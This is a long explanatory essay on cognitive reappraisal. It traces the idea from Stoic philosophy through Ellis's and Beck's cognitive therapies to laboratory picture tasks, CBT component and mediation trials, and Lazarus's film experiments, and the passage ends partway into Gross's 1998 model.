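# Cognitive reappraisal: how reframing changes human emotion, and which measurements could test it in AI systems

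## What is cognitive reappraisal, and how is it tested?

Cognitive reappraisal, commonly called reframing, is changing how one interprets a situation in order to change the emotion it causes. It is a core part of cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment for depression and anxiety. Psychologists have studied it more than almost any other way of managing emotion.

Suppose a woman messages a friend and has had no answer by evening. She feels hurt if she thinks the friend doesn't like her, but may feel no more than impatience if she thinks the friend is busy. Young, Sandman and Craske (2019) use this example in *Positive and Negative Emotion Regulation in Adolescence* to explain reappraisal. The idea is appealing because the woman may be able to change how she interprets the silence even though she can't make her friend answer.

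### Emotion, appraisal and regulation

Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, but it can be described as a response to something that matters to a person, with a feeling, an outward expression and changes in the body. Gross and Barrett (2011) describe a dispute over how closely these parts are linked. Some theorists think each emotion has its own fairly consistent pattern of feeling, expression and bodily response. Others argue that the parts are only loosely linked, and that the same emotion can look quite different from one occasion to the next. If the links are loose, reappraisal could ease the feeling while the heart kept racing, and no single measurement would settle whether the emotion had changed.

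An appraisal is a person's evaluation of what a situation means for their goals and concerns, whether or not they put it into words. The woman with the phone wants to keep her friend, and she takes the silence as a threat to the friendship. Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, whose work on stress the review *Psychological Resilience* summarises, argued that a person's appraisal of an event, more than the event itself, produces the stress response. The review gives the example of someone whose partner asks for a divorce. They may see the ruin of their own and their children's lives, or something painful that also leaves room for a healthier relationship later. The milder appraisal still includes the pain, so reappraisal need not mean pretending that a bad event is good.

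Emotion regulation is any attempt to influence which emotions one has, how strong they are, or how one shows them. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, treat reappraisal as one of many strategies for doing this. Gross's process model sorts these strategies by when they act as an emotion develops.

Reappraisal has two main forms. Reinterpretation changes how a person understands the event, such as its cause or outcome. The woman might think that her friend is busy or will answer tomorrow. Distancing changes the person's standpoint, so that the woman looks at her evening as a detached observer might. In *Detaching from the negative by reappraisal*, researchers gave participants a distancing thought to use while viewing unpleasant photographs: "It is a newspaper picture, and I am not involved".

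The woman could also handle the evening in ways that are not reappraisal:

- She could turn the phone over and do a crossword. That is distraction, which moves attention away and leaves her reading of the silence as it was.
- She could notice that she is hurt and let the hurt be there, without trying to weaken it. That is acceptance.
- She could go on feeling hurt while smiling at her flatmate and saying that all is well. That is expressive suppression, hiding the outward signs of an emotion while having it.

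Reappraisal and suppression are easy to confuse in practice. Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, showed 120 people a disgusting film. He told some of them to think about the film in a way that would make them feel nothing, which is reappraisal. He told others to behave so that an onlooker could not tell they were feeling anything, which is suppression. A participant who follows either instruction well will look calm, so an observer can't tell from the face alone which one they are following.

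### The picture task

Most laboratory studies of reappraisal use photographs. Many come from the International Affective Picture System, a collection of pictures that earlier volunteers rated for how pleasant and how arousing they are. Of the 30 unpleasant pictures used in *Sleep quality and neural circuit function supporting emotion regulation*, 21 showed illness or injury, and the rest showed violence, members of hate groups, transport accidents and human waste.

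McRae, Hughes and colleagues (2010), in *The Neural Bases of Distraction and Reappraisal*, ran a typical reappraisal experiment inside a brain scanner. In a trial with an unpleasant picture, the participant saw the word "attend" or "decrease" for two seconds, then the picture for eight seconds. After "attend", she looked at the picture and let her natural reaction come. After "decrease", she kept looking but searched for a reading that made the scene less bad, for instance that a man who seems ill is only tired. She then made a short key-press and rated how negative she felt by stopping a bar as it grew from "weak" (0) towards "strong" (7). She rested for two and a half seconds before the next cue. Each participant completed 160 trials, some with neutral pictures as a baseline.

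Some trials in that experiment opened with a string of six letters instead of a word. Participants had to remember the letters while the picture was on the screen. This task is a form of distraction because it occupies people without offering them a new way to understand the picture.

Other laboratories show the picture before the instruction. *Rethinking Feelings* (Ochsner, Bunge and colleagues, 2013), an influential brain-imaging study that first appeared in 2002, showed participants each picture for four seconds, then asked them either to attend to their feelings or to reappraise for another four. One photograph showed women crying outside a church, which participants could interpret as a wedding instead of a funeral. Showing the picture first gives an emotion time to arise, so participants must change something already under way. If the instruction comes first, they can prepare, and part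 of what the researchers measure may be an emotion that never fully formed.

The design lets each participant serve as their own comparison, because everyone does both the viewing and the reappraising. Researchers also rotate the photographs, so that a picture one participant simply views is a picture another reappraises. This keeps them from mistaking the effect of a milder set of images for successful reappraisal. But researchers can't directly observe what a participant does during those few seconds. McRae and colleagues had people speak their reappraisals aloud in practice sessions, to catch anyone who was looking away or staring at a dull corner of the image. Ochsner and colleagues asked participants afterwards, and they reported using some other strategy on fewer than 4% of the trials with highly negative pictures. That is reassuring, but it relies on self-report.

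The task also differs from the situation of the woman and her phone. Young and colleagues note the concern that spending about eight seconds on each picture poorly reflects how people regulate emotion in daily life. The photographs also show strangers, whose troubles won't affect the viewer later. So the task tests whether people can reappraise on request, with material that hardly affects their own goals, but not whether they do so unprompted when a friendship is at stake.

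### Calculating reappraisal success

This task is usually scored by reappraisal success, which is a person's average negative rating when simply viewing unpleasant pictures minus their average when reappraising pictures of the same kind. Ochsner and colleagues scored their participants this way, and *Endurance Exercise Enhances Emotional Valence and Emotion Regulation* uses the same subtraction with ratings from 1 (not at all unpleasant) to 7 (very unpleasant). Here are invented ratings on that scale for two people, with four pictures in each condition.

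| | Ratings when viewing | Average | Ratings when reappraising | Average | Reappraisal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6, 5, 7, 6 | 6.0 | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 4.0 | 3, 2, 4, 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Ana scores twice as high as Ben, yet Ben ends up less upset. The score measures how far a person's rating drops, and Ana's rating started higher. Because ratings can't go below 1, Ben could score at most 3.0 however skilful he was, while Ana could score up to 5.0. A high score may therefore belong to someone who regulates emotion well or to someone who reacts strongly in the first place.

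Young and colleagues point out that people may report less negative feeling because they were told to feel less, whether or not they feel any better. Psychologists call this a demand effect, in which people change their answers or behaviour because they guess what the experimenter wants. McRae and colleagues tried to limit it by asking participants for honest ratings and telling them that a reappraisal might fail.

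### Measurements other than ratings

These worries are one reason researchers look for a signature of reappraisal, a measurable change that accompanies it and helps distinguish it from distraction, suppression or effort alone. They use six main kinds of measurement. Self-reports are people's ratings of what they feel, usually given right after each picture. Trait questionnaires measure how a person usually handles emotion; the best known, the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire, has separate scales for reappraisal and suppression. Electrodes on the face detect small muscle contractions, especially in the muscle that draws the brows into a frown. Bodily measures include heart rate, sweating, pupil width and how strongly a person blinks when startled. Scalp recordings track the brain's electrical activity, including the late positive potential (LPP), a slow wave that is larger for emotional than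 for neutral pictures. Brain scans, mostly functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), track changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of nerve cell activity.

None of these measurements captures emotion directly. The pupil, for example, widens with both emotional arousal and mental effort, and reappraisal takes effort. A measurement can therefore change because of cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires, even if the emotion stays the same.

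### Reading the numbers

Effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the typical spread of values around their average. If a group's ratings average 5.0 in the viewing condition and 4.0 in the reappraisal condition, with a standard deviation of 1.25, then d is (5.0 − 4.0) / 1.25 = 0.8. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

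The effect size d depends on which standard deviation researchers divide by. Among the 15 women whom Ochsner and colleagues scanned, ratings of the most upsetting pictures fell from 3.48 to 1.90 on a four-point scale, a drop of 1.58 points. The drop varied little between women. The published test result implies a standard deviation of only about 0.35, which gives a d of roughly 4.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves could give a very different number, so two values of d are comparable only when researchers calculated them in the same way.

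A correlation, written r, describes how closely two quantities go together. It runs from −1 (as one rises, the other falls in perfect step) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (they rise together in perfect step). Ochsner and colleagues found an r of 0.81 between reappraisal success and activity in a spot in the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. That would be a very strong link, but the study had only 15 people, and the researchers searched the whole brain for the places where the link was strongest, which tends to exaggerate the correlations found.

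A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Rethinking the link between cognitive control and emotion regulation* (2026), for instance, draws on 70 studies and 10,524 people to estimate how reappraisal relates to abilities such as holding back a habitual response. Pooling reduces the effect of chance in small samples, but it can't correct a flaw that all the studies share. If disappointing results went unpublished, the combined estimate will also be too optimistic.

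The distinction between within-person and between-person effects causes the most trouble in this field. A within-person effect is a difference between conditions in the same people, and a between-person effect is a difference between one person and another. When Ana and Ben from the earlier example reappraise, activity in some brain region might rise by one unit in Ana and three units in Ben. Each would feel less negative as activity rose, but Ben's ratings of negative feeling could still drop less than Ana's. The region would then become more active when people reappraise, even though the people with the largest increases were not the best at reappraising.

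For years, researchers used activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, during reappraisal to infer how well a person could regulate emotion. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Major brain study* (2026) reports that 32 teams tested this inference in 40 sets of scans from up to 2,175 people and found that prefrontal activity did not indicate a given person's ability. Carmen Morawetz, one of the study's leaders, stresses that brain activity can still show how emotions change within a single person.

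### When is a reframing real?

The woman with the phone can tell herself aloud ten times that her friend is busy, but if she does not believe it, she may stay just as hurt. Maurizio Sicorello, who led the 40-dataset study, suggests that whether people find a new interpretation credible may matter more than any trained mental "muscle". Reappraisal, by definition, requires her appraisal to change. But researchers cannot measure an appraisal directly. They can only measure the effects that should follow from it, and those effects do not always change together. Bo, Wager and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Dissociation of Human Amygdala Response to Negative Affect*, found that reappraisal lowered people's ratings without reliably changing the response of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that responds to emotionally important events. In *Emotion regulation or dual task*,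 people reported strengthening or weakening their emotions as instructed, but the LPP shrank in both cases. These results leave open what must change, besides the words, for a reframing to count as real.

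## How did the idea pass from the Stoics to cognitive therapy?

The Stoics thought that to reframe an event, a person has to stop believing something. Zeno of Citium founded their school in Athens around 300 BCE, and Romans were still studying its teachings centuries later. Modern therapists like to quote a line from that later period, when Epictetus wrote in *The Handbook* that people are "disturbed not by things, but by the views which they take of things".

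Epictetus, a former slave who taught around 100 CE, supports the line with an argument. If death were terrible in itself, Socrates would have found it terrible, and he didn't. So the terror must come from the opinion that death is terrible. The argument shows that two people can meet the same event with different emotions, but not that only their opinions differ, since Socrates may also have had an unusually calm temperament.

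### The Stoic theory, step by step

For the Stoics, an emotion begins with an impression, which is how a situation strikes someone. The woman whose friend hasn't answered her message gets the impression that she is losing the friendship and that this is dreadful. She can assent to the impression, accepting it as true, or withhold assent, and she has an emotion in the Stoic sense only if she assents. Cicero, in *Tusculan Disputations*, a Latin dialogue of 45 BCE that preserves much of the theory, reports that the Stoics blamed emotions on assent given without good grounds.

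Her assent covers two claims. She accepts that something bad is happening, and she accepts that it is fitting to react to it. Richard Sorabji, a historian of ancient philosophy, explains this double judgement in *The Emotions as Value Judgements in Chrysippus*, in the Gifford Archives. Chrysippus led the Stoic school in the later third century BCE, and his books survive only in other writers' quotations. The Stoics sorted all emotions under four headings:

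| Emotion | What the person thinks is there | What reaction seems fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Something bad, now | A sinking or contraction of the mind |
| Pleasure | Something good, now | A lift or expansion of the mind |
| Fear | Something bad, to come | Avoiding it |
| Appetite | Something good, to come | Reaching for it |

More specific emotions fall under these. Pity is distress at another person's misfortune, and anger is an appetite for revenge. The Stoics meant the "contraction" literally. They thought the mind was a physical thing in the chest, and Chrysippus argued that people can feel it move there when they are upset.

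Zeno and Chrysippus disagreed about how the judgement relates to the emotion. According to Sorabji, Zeno thought that distress was the contraction and that a judgement caused it, while Chrysippus thought that distress was the judgement itself and that the contraction accompanied it. The difference matters for testing the theory. If distress is a judgement, then removing the judgement removes the distress by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. If the judgement causes the distress, researchers can test whether it always does so and whether other things cause distress too. Modern therapists make the causal claim, which puts them closer to Zeno.

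### How to console a mourner

A Stoic who wants to relieve someone's grief can question whether something bad has happened or whether grieving is the fitting response. Cleanthes, who led the school before Chrysippus, took the first approach. Stoics held that only moral failings are truly bad, so he told mourners that their loss was not bad at all. Cicero objects that only a perfectly wise person could accept this, and that such a person would not need comforting.

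He adds a case that Cleanthes' method can't handle. Socrates once persuaded Alcibiades, a young aristocrat, that he was no better than a porter, and Alcibiades begged him in tears to make him virtuous. By Cleanthes' own standards, Alcibiades was right to think that his condition was bad. Sorabji explains that Chrysippus could still try to help him by leaving that judgement alone and asking whether sinking into misery was a fitting response. Chrysippus' method could therefore also be used on people who had never accepted Stoic ethics.

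Cicero lists the ways rival schools consoled mourners, an early inventory of emotion regulation. Aristotle's followers argued that the loss was bad but not very bad. The Epicureans turned the mourner's attention towards good things, which psychologists would now call distraction. The Cyrenaics pointed out that nothing unexpected had happened. Chrysippus tried to remove the mourner's belief that she had a duty to grieve. Cicero thought this method sound in principle but hard to use on someone in distress. When he wrote a book to console himself after his daughter's death, he tried all of these methods.

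From watching mourners, Cicero concluded that they believed they had a duty to grieve. Mourners who caught themselves talking cheerfully would stop, reproach themselves and go back to lamenting, and parents punished children who played while the household was in mourning. He also describes how the friends of the general Pompey saw him fatally wounded, spent the next hours urging their rowers to escape, and began to weep only when they reached Tyre. Cicero infers that grief is voluntary, because people can put it off.

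The story of Pompey's friends is weaker evidence than the others. They were frightened and busy, so they may have had no attention left for grief. Sorabji raises this possibility in another chapter, *Posidonius: Judgements Insufficient for Emotion*, in the Gifford Archives. A person escaping from a fire may judge correctly that she is in danger and should flee, yet feel no fear until she is safe and her attention shifts, even though her judgement stays the same throughout.

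### Reactions that are not yet emotions

People also blush, tremble and cry without having decided anything, which is a problem for a theory that makes emotion depend on assent. In *To Novatus on Anger*, the Roman statesman Seneca answers that such reactions are the beginnings of emotion, not emotions themselves. Nobody can reason away a shiver when cold water hits the skin, or dizziness at the edge of a cliff. The bravest soldier may turn pale while he puts on his armour. Readers in Seneca's time felt alarm at the story of Hannibal outside the walls of Rome, although Hannibal had died two centuries earlier.

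He then describes how anger grows out of one. A man has the impression that someone has wronged him, and feels a jolt he can't prevent. Next he judges that the wrong makes it right to take revenge. If he goes further, he wants revenge whether it is right or not, and reason no longer controls him. Seneca thinks reason can stop anger at the moment of judgement, because anger produced by one judgement can be removed by another. Practice and constant watchfulness may weaken the initial jolt but won't eliminate it.

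In *Seneca's Defence: First Movements as Answering Posidonius*, in the Gifford Archives, Sorabji shows how a person could use the distinction to stay in control. Someone whose knees are knocking can tell herself that this is only a shock and not yet fear. That gives her a moment to act, and she must also use it to question the impression behind the shock, because the label will help little if she remains convinced that disaster has come. The woman with the phone might notice her stomach drop, recognise it as a jolt, and ask whether a silent evening means she has lost a friend.

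If Seneca is right, a pale face or a pounding heart is weak evidence that a person is afraid. The Greek writer Plutarch thought the Stoics were cheating. Sorabji reports his complaint that when tears and trembling proved them wrong, they gave these reactions a different name.

Plutarch had a point, because if a Stoic may call every reaction that outlasts a change of judgement a "first movement", no observation can count against the theory. Seneca therefore needs an independent way to tell a first movement from an emotion. He offers one when he says that real anger pushes a person towards revenge and real fear towards flight, while a first movement alone leads to no such aim. This test helps with anger and fear, but much less with grief, which often leads to no particular action.

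### Can grief fade while the belief stays?

As a young man, Cicero met survivors of Corinth, a Greek city that a Roman army had destroyed, and noticed that the ruins upset him more than they upset the Corinthians. The Corinthians presumably still thought that losing their city was bad, so if grief is a judgement, it is unclear why their grief had faded.

Chrysippus knew about this difficulty and admitted that a mourner may still believe her situation is bad while the contraction and the impulse to contract both ease. Sorabji takes him to mean that she no longer thinks grieving is fitting. That reading would save the theory, because she would no longer hold one of the two judgements.

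Zeno seems to have built a different answer into his definition of distress, which requires a "fresh" opinion that something bad is present. Later Stoics explained that an old opinion could still be fresh. Their example, which Cicero repeats, was Artemisia, queen of Caria, who built the Mausoleum for her dead husband. Her opinion stayed fresh for the rest of her life, and she grieved until she died.

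Posidonius, a Stoic of the early first century BCE, objected that the word "fresh" explained nothing. The example of Artemisia supports him. If a belief counts as fresh for as long as it still hurts, then it is circular to say that grief fades because the belief is no longer fresh. Cicero later wrote that time allows people to reflect on a loss and to get used to it, and that either way the loss comes to look smaller. This does explain why grief fades, but it requires dropping the premise that the belief has stayed the same.

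Posidonius took his explanation from Plato. He compared the emotional part of the mind to a horse that bolts with its rider. The rider can't stop it by argument, but can take the reins again once the horse has had its fill of running and is tired. A person worn out by grief may therefore feel little, even though her beliefs haven't changed. Cicero argued that when the cause of grief and the mourner are both the same, only reflection can explain why the grief has changed. Posidonius would reply that the mourner has changed, because she is exhausted.

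He also objected that people can believe on good authority that some evil is close and feel no fear until they picture it. If he was right, a judgement is not enough to produce an emotion, and an argument that changes only the judgement may leave the emotion unchanged. Sorabji thinks this is a good point and notes that modern cognitive therapists also put great weight on mental images.

Neither side could measure anything, and the dispute continued after antiquity. It applies directly to therapy, where a patient who feels better after three months may have changed her beliefs, or her distress may have faded while her beliefs stayed the same.

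### Ellis and Beck

Albert Ellis, an American clinical psychologist, developed what became rational emotive behaviour therapy in the 1950s. EBSCO's *Rational emotive therapy* reports that in 1989 Ellis named Epictetus and the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius as philosophical origins of the therapy. He also credited Alfred Adler, an early psychotherapist who held that people's behaviour comes from their ideas.

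Ellis arranged the theory as a sequence of letters. In *Rational Emotive Behavior Therapy*, he writes that an activating event (A) may seem to cause an emotional consequence (C), but that the person's beliefs (B) largely create it. The therapist then helps the patient dispute (D) the irrational beliefs. For the woman with the phone, A is the silence, B is what she believes about it, and C is the hurt.

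Ellis focused on beliefs that take the form of demands. EBSCO lists demands that people make on themselves ("I must always perform well"), on others ("You must always treat me considerately") and on life in general. Ellis might ask the woman why her friend must answer by evening. She would prefer an answer, but no law of nature guarantees her one. They could have this conversation without knowing what the friend was doing that day. Chrysippus similarly worked on the mourner's response without disputing the facts of the loss.

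Ellis's goal was milder than the Stoics'. *Rational Emotive Behavior Therapy*, an article from the therapy practice Get Therapy Birmingham, explains that the therapy treats sadness and concern as healthy and aims to replace depression and anxiety with these feelings. The Stoics allowed their ideal wise person calm versions of appetite, pleasure and fear but, Cicero reports, no calm version of distress. Ellis would count therapy as a success even if his patient left still sad about her friend.

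Aaron Beck reached similar ideas from a different starting point. He was a psychiatrist trained in psychoanalysis, and in the 1950s he set out to confirm the theory that depression is anger turned inward. He looked for the anger in depressed patients' dreams and came to think the theory was wrong. He was struck that patients saw themselves as people who had lost or failed. EBSCO's *Cognitive Therapy (CT)* describes two ideas he built on such observations. Automatic thoughts are negative thoughts that arise spontaneously, and schemata are core beliefs that people form early in life.

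In his 1976 book *Cognitive Therapy and the Emotional Disorders*, Beck traced the philosophy behind his therapy back to the Stoics, but said little more about the connection. Donald Robertson (*The Philosophy of Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy (CBT)*) emphasises that the therapy's founders called Stoicism its "philosophical origins". That seems fair for Ellis. Beck's connection to the Stoics seems looser, since he worked mainly from what his patients told him and may have recognised the Stoic precedent afterwards.

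An automatic thought is still much like a Stoic impression. It comes involuntarily and seems true, but the person can examine it before accepting it. Beck changed how the person examines it. A Stoic such as Cleanthes already knew what he would conclude, because he believed as a matter of ethics that losing a friend is no evil. Beck's patient treats the thought as a hypothesis and looks for evidence. Sorabji draws the same contrast in the Gresham College lecture *Facing Things Stoically*, where he says that modern therapists often work on judgements about what is likely to happen, while the Stoics asked whether it would matter if it did.

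### A thought record from start to finish

Beck's main tool for this examination is the thought record, a form patients fill in between sessions. The version in *Cognitive Therapy of Depression*, the 1979 manual he co-wrote, has columns for the situation, the emotion, the automatic thought, a rational response and the outcome. Many later versions add space for evidence on each side. Here is an invented record for the woman with the phone.

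| Step | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Situation | I messaged her at noon. It is nine in the evening and she hasn't answered. |
| Emotion | Hurt, 80 out of 100 |
| Automatic thought | "She doesn't like me any more." I believe this 85%. |
| Evidence for | Nine hours without an answer. She was short with me last week. |
| Evidence against | Last month she took two days to answer and then invited me to dinner. She started a new job on Monday. She is slow with everyone. |
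| Response | "I don't know why she hasn't answered. Being busy fits what I know better than dislike does." I believe this 70%. |
| Outcome | I now believe the automatic thought 35%. Hurt, 40 out of 100 |

The first row takes some discipline, because the woman must write only what a camera could have recorded. "She is ignoring me" would not belong there, since it already contains an interpretation. Following this rule, she separates the event from her reading of it, as Epictetus asked.

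The patient then rates separately how strong the feeling is and how much she believes the thought, because a thought she half doubts can still upset her badly, and one she finds convincing may not bother her much. The belief score is the modern counterpart of Stoic assent, except that assent is all or nothing, while Beck's patient can believe a thought 85%.

The evidence rows matter most. Here a good therapist asks questions rather than supplying answers, partly because patients find their own reasons more convincing. The woman also includes her friend's curt manner last week, because if she left it out, she would probably remember it later and stop believing the exercise.

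In her response, she writes only that she doesn't know and that one explanation fits better than another. She doesn't claim that her friend adores her, because nothing on the page supports that. Between the third row and the last, her belief in the automatic thought drops by 50 points and her hurt by 40.

She can also test the response by ringing her friend the next day. Suppose the friend says she was annoyed because the woman had cancelled a dinner. Then the record led to the wrong conclusion, and the therapist would not try to talk the woman out of what she has learned. They might discuss how to apologise, or they might ask, as Ellis and the Stoics would have at the start, how bad it really is when a friend is cross for a week.

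### Truer, or merely less upsetting

The main difference between cognitive therapy and the reappraisal that psychologists study in the laboratory is whether accuracy matters. A therapist, like the Stoics, wants people to reach a more accurate judgement, while a participant in the picture task needs only a less upsetting one. If she decides that a man who looks ill is just tired, nobody checks whether she is right, and she doesn't have to believe it after the picture has gone.

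A comforting mistake can harm a patient. If the friend is angry and the woman persuades herself that the friend is busy, she may miss the chance to put things right. Someone who reads every symptom as harmless will feel calmer but may see a doctor too late.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Ancient philosophers sometimes recommended thoughts they knew to be false. Sorabji mentions advice to think of a dead son as merely absent, or of an unpleasant crowd as a festival. And some laboratory reappraisals are true, as when a participant tells herself that she is looking at a newspaper picture and is not involved. But a false thought would count as equally successful if it lowered her ratings as much.

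So the picture task can't settle whether more accurate thinking makes people well. Only clinical studies can do that.

### Does changed thinking cause recovery?

Cognitive behavioural therapy helps many people with depression and anxiety. Ellis and Beck thought it helps by changing patients' beliefs, but that theory could be wrong even though the treatment works. Get Therapy Birmingham cites as evidence for the theory a 2018 meta-analysis of 84 studies, in which Ellis's therapy had medium effects on both patients' outcomes and their irrational beliefs. This doesn't establish that the change in beliefs made patients feel better. People who are recovering also tend to think less bleakly, so the recovery may have come first. Or something else, such as a trusted therapist or a busier week, may have improved both.

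In *A Component Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression*, Neil Jacobson, Keith Dobson and colleagues (1996) tested whether patients would still recover without the cognitive techniques. They randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to three treatments. One group received only behavioural activation, in which therapists help patients plan rewarding activities and carry them out. A second group also learned to challenge automatic thoughts. The third received the full therapy, including work on core beliefs. Four experienced cognitive therapists, who favoured the full version, delivered all three treatments.

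The full therapy did no better than the others, either at the end of treatment or six months later. Patients who only planned activities also changed their negative thinking as much as patients who spent weeks examining it.

The trial makes it unlikely that Beck's cognitive techniques add a large benefit, but it can't rule out a modest one. The groups had about 50 people each, so the standard error of an effect size d is roughly √(2/50) = 0.2, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 0.4 in either direction. Even if the groups had come out exactly equal, the cognitive techniques could still have added a benefit of nearly 0.4, which many patients would be glad to have.

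Pim Cuijpers and colleagues (2019) reviewed trials of this kind in *Component Studies of Psychological Treatments of Adult Depression* and found only one large enough to detect a small effect. The others could not reliably detect an effect size below about 0.55. In the large trial, patients did better when therapists added training in emotion regulation skills to cognitive behavioural therapy.

Toshi Furukawa and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem of small trials by pooling 76 of them in *Dismantling, Optimising, and Personalising Internet Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*. They compared programmes with and without a given component. Behavioural activation showed the clearest benefit, and challenging thoughts showed no benefit as clear. This fits Jacobson's result, though many programmes teach both, which makes it hard to attribute the benefit to either one.

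### What mediation studies can show

Other researchers keep the therapy whole and measure patients' thinking during treatment. They then use mediation analysis to test whether changes in thinking statistically account for the benefit. Suppose therapy raises patients' confidence in their ability to reappraise by 1.5 points more than a waiting list does, and that, among people who got the same treatment, each extra point of confidence goes with 8 fewer points of anxiety. If therapy lowers anxiety by 20 points in all, researchers would attribute 12 of those points (1.5 × 8) to the increase in confidence.

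In *Cognitive Reappraisal Self-Efficacy Mediates the Effects of Individual Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (2012), Philippe Goldin and colleagues randomly assigned 75 adults with social anxiety disorder to 16 sessions of therapy or to a waiting list. Patients in therapy became less anxious and more confident that they could reappraise, and the gain in confidence statistically accounted for part of the reduction in anxiety.

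The 8 is the least reliable number in the calculation. Random assignment makes the two treatment groups comparable, so the 1.5 and the 20 are trustworthy estimates of what therapy did. But patients weren't randomly assigned to gain more or less confidence. One patient may have had a kinder manager, felt less anxious at work as a result, and concluded that she had become good at reappraising. She would add to the 8 as much as a patient whose reappraising had calmed her. Goldin's team measured confidence and anxiety only before and after treatment, so we can't tell which changed first. Both measures were also self-reports, and a grateful patient may overstate her improvement on both.

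A later trial makes the result harder to interpret. *Group CBT versus MBSR for Social Anxiety Disorder* (Goldin and colleagues, 2016) compared group cognitive behavioural therapy, mindfulness training and a waiting list in 108 people. Mindfulness training teaches people to notice their thoughts without disputing them. Anxiety fell about equally in the two treatments, and people in both reported reappraising more often. If reappraisal increases even when nobody teaches it, it could be how both treatments work, or people could find it easier once they feel better.

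Antidepressants raise the same question about depression. Ioana Cristea and colleagues (2015) pooled 26 trials in *The Effects of Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Adult Depression on Dysfunctional Thinking*. The therapy reduced dysfunctional thinking more than control conditions did, but not significantly more or less than medication. Since medication works without arguing against a patient's bleak thoughts, its effect on thinking suggests that these thoughts are at least partly a symptom of depression and ease as it lifts.

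Defenders of cognitive therapy can reasonably answer much of this. Stefan Hofmann (2008), in *Common Misconceptions about Cognitive Mediation of Treatment Change*, argues that critics have confused cognitive techniques with cognitive change. The theory is that beliefs keep people ill, not that discussion is the only way to change them. The woman who rings her friend and gets a warm answer has probably changed her belief more than any form could. On this view, Jacobson's patients recovered through activity because they learned from it that they were less helpless than they had thought, and Beck should have expected the equal change in their thinking.

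The answer defends the theory but weakens the case for thought records, which patients may not need if planning a walk changes beliefs just as effectively. It also makes the theory harder to test, since its defenders can now credit almost any recovery to a change in belief. They need evidence that beliefs change before patients recover.

There is some evidence that changes in belief come before improvement in depression. Tony Tang and Robert DeRubeis (1999), in *Sudden Gains and Critical Sessions in Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, studied patients whose depression dropped sharply between one session and the next. Raters examined recordings of the session just before the drop and of an earlier session with the same patient. They found many more changes of belief in the session just before the drop. This order fits Beck's theory and is hard to explain if bleak thinking is only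 a symptom of depression.

It still isn't proof, because better sleep could weaken a patient's belief first and improve her mood a few days later. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different interpretations and keep everything else the same. The picture task comes close, but participants can drop their new interpretation as soon as the screen goes blank.

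## What does Gross's model say changes when a person reframes an event?

Richard Lazarus tried something close to this at the University of California, Berkeley in the 1960s. He showed different groups of people the same distressing film, gave them different interpretations of it, and measured how upset they became. James Gross regards these experiments as the first evidence that something like reappraisal can change an emotion. In 1998 Gross proposed a model of at what point in an emotion such a change happens.

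### One film, several interpretations

Lazarus relied mainly on two films. One showed a genital operation that the Arunta people of Australia performed as a male rite of passage. The other was a safety film for woodworkers in which one worker gets his finger cut off and a board flung from a circular saw kills another.

Lazarus (1993), in *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions*, describes recorded passages that he and his colleagues played to viewers before the films. One denied the harm, claiming that the people in the film were not hurt or that the accidents were staged. Another was detached, presenting the operation as interesting anthropology and the accidents as teaching material. A third emphasized severe pain and infection. Viewers who heard the denial or the detached passage reported less distress than viewers whom the researchers had not tried to influence, and they showed smaller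 reactions in heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of sweating. The passage about pain and infection made all these reactions stronger.

In today's terms, the denial passage offers a reinterpretation and the detached passage offers a form of distancing. Lazarus had taken the ideas of denial and detachment from psychoanalysis, which treats them as defences against threat. The results led him to move from these defences to a more general theory of appraisal.

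In a 1964 experiment, Lazarus and Alfert found that a denying commentary reduced stress more when it introduced the film than when it played as a soundtrack. Viewers with a strong tendency to deny threats admitted to less distress than other viewers, but their bodies showed more stress.

In a 2002 review, Gross raised doubts about the 1964 work. The groups had waited different lengths of time between the baseline measurement and the film. Skin conductance can drift while people sit still, so the unequal waits may explain part of the difference between the groups. Gross also cites *Are stress responses influenced by cognitive appraisal?* (Steptoe and Vögele, 1986) as a later failure to replicate the effect.

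The films were also limited as a model of reframing because the experimenter supplied the interpretation, whereas in ordinary life people have to find their own. Koriat, Melkman and colleagues (1972), in *The self-control of emotional reactions to a stressful film*, asked male students to do this with the woodworking film. All 115 students watched it twice on the first day without special instructions. On the next two days, 78 of them watched it once while letting themselves get as upset as they could and once while staying as detached as they could. The other 37 simply watched it again. The researchers gave the example of a surgeon who had taken out his own appendix to show what they meant by detachment. The students could use any method except not paying attention.

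Afterwards the students rated their arousal relative to the first viewing, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). They averaged about 1.6 when detached and 2.5 when involved. Detachment should also have reduced the rise in heart rate at the accidents, but it did not. On the second day, heart rate rose by an average of 14.8 beats per minute among students who were trying to stay detached and 14.2 among those who were simply watching. On the third day, the figures were 12.5 and 11.9. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

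Koriat and colleagues saw two possible explanations. The students may have failed to detach themselves, or they may have succeeded but been physically aroused by the effort. We can't tell which from the ratings, because the students who simply watched gave no comparable rating. Some of the drop in reported arousal may also have come from seeing the same accidents for the third or fourth time.

### The five families of 1998

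Gross (1998), in *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, sorted strategies for regulating emotion by the point at which each has its main effect as an emotion develops. By the 1990s, one research team had collected more than 200 ways in which people manage their moods, but Gross thought lists like this stayed too close to behaviour to explain much. He also decided against sorting strategies by what people try to change, such as the feeling or the facial expression, because that would group very different strategies together. For example, a person can keep a straight face by rethinking the situation or by relaxing the muscles.

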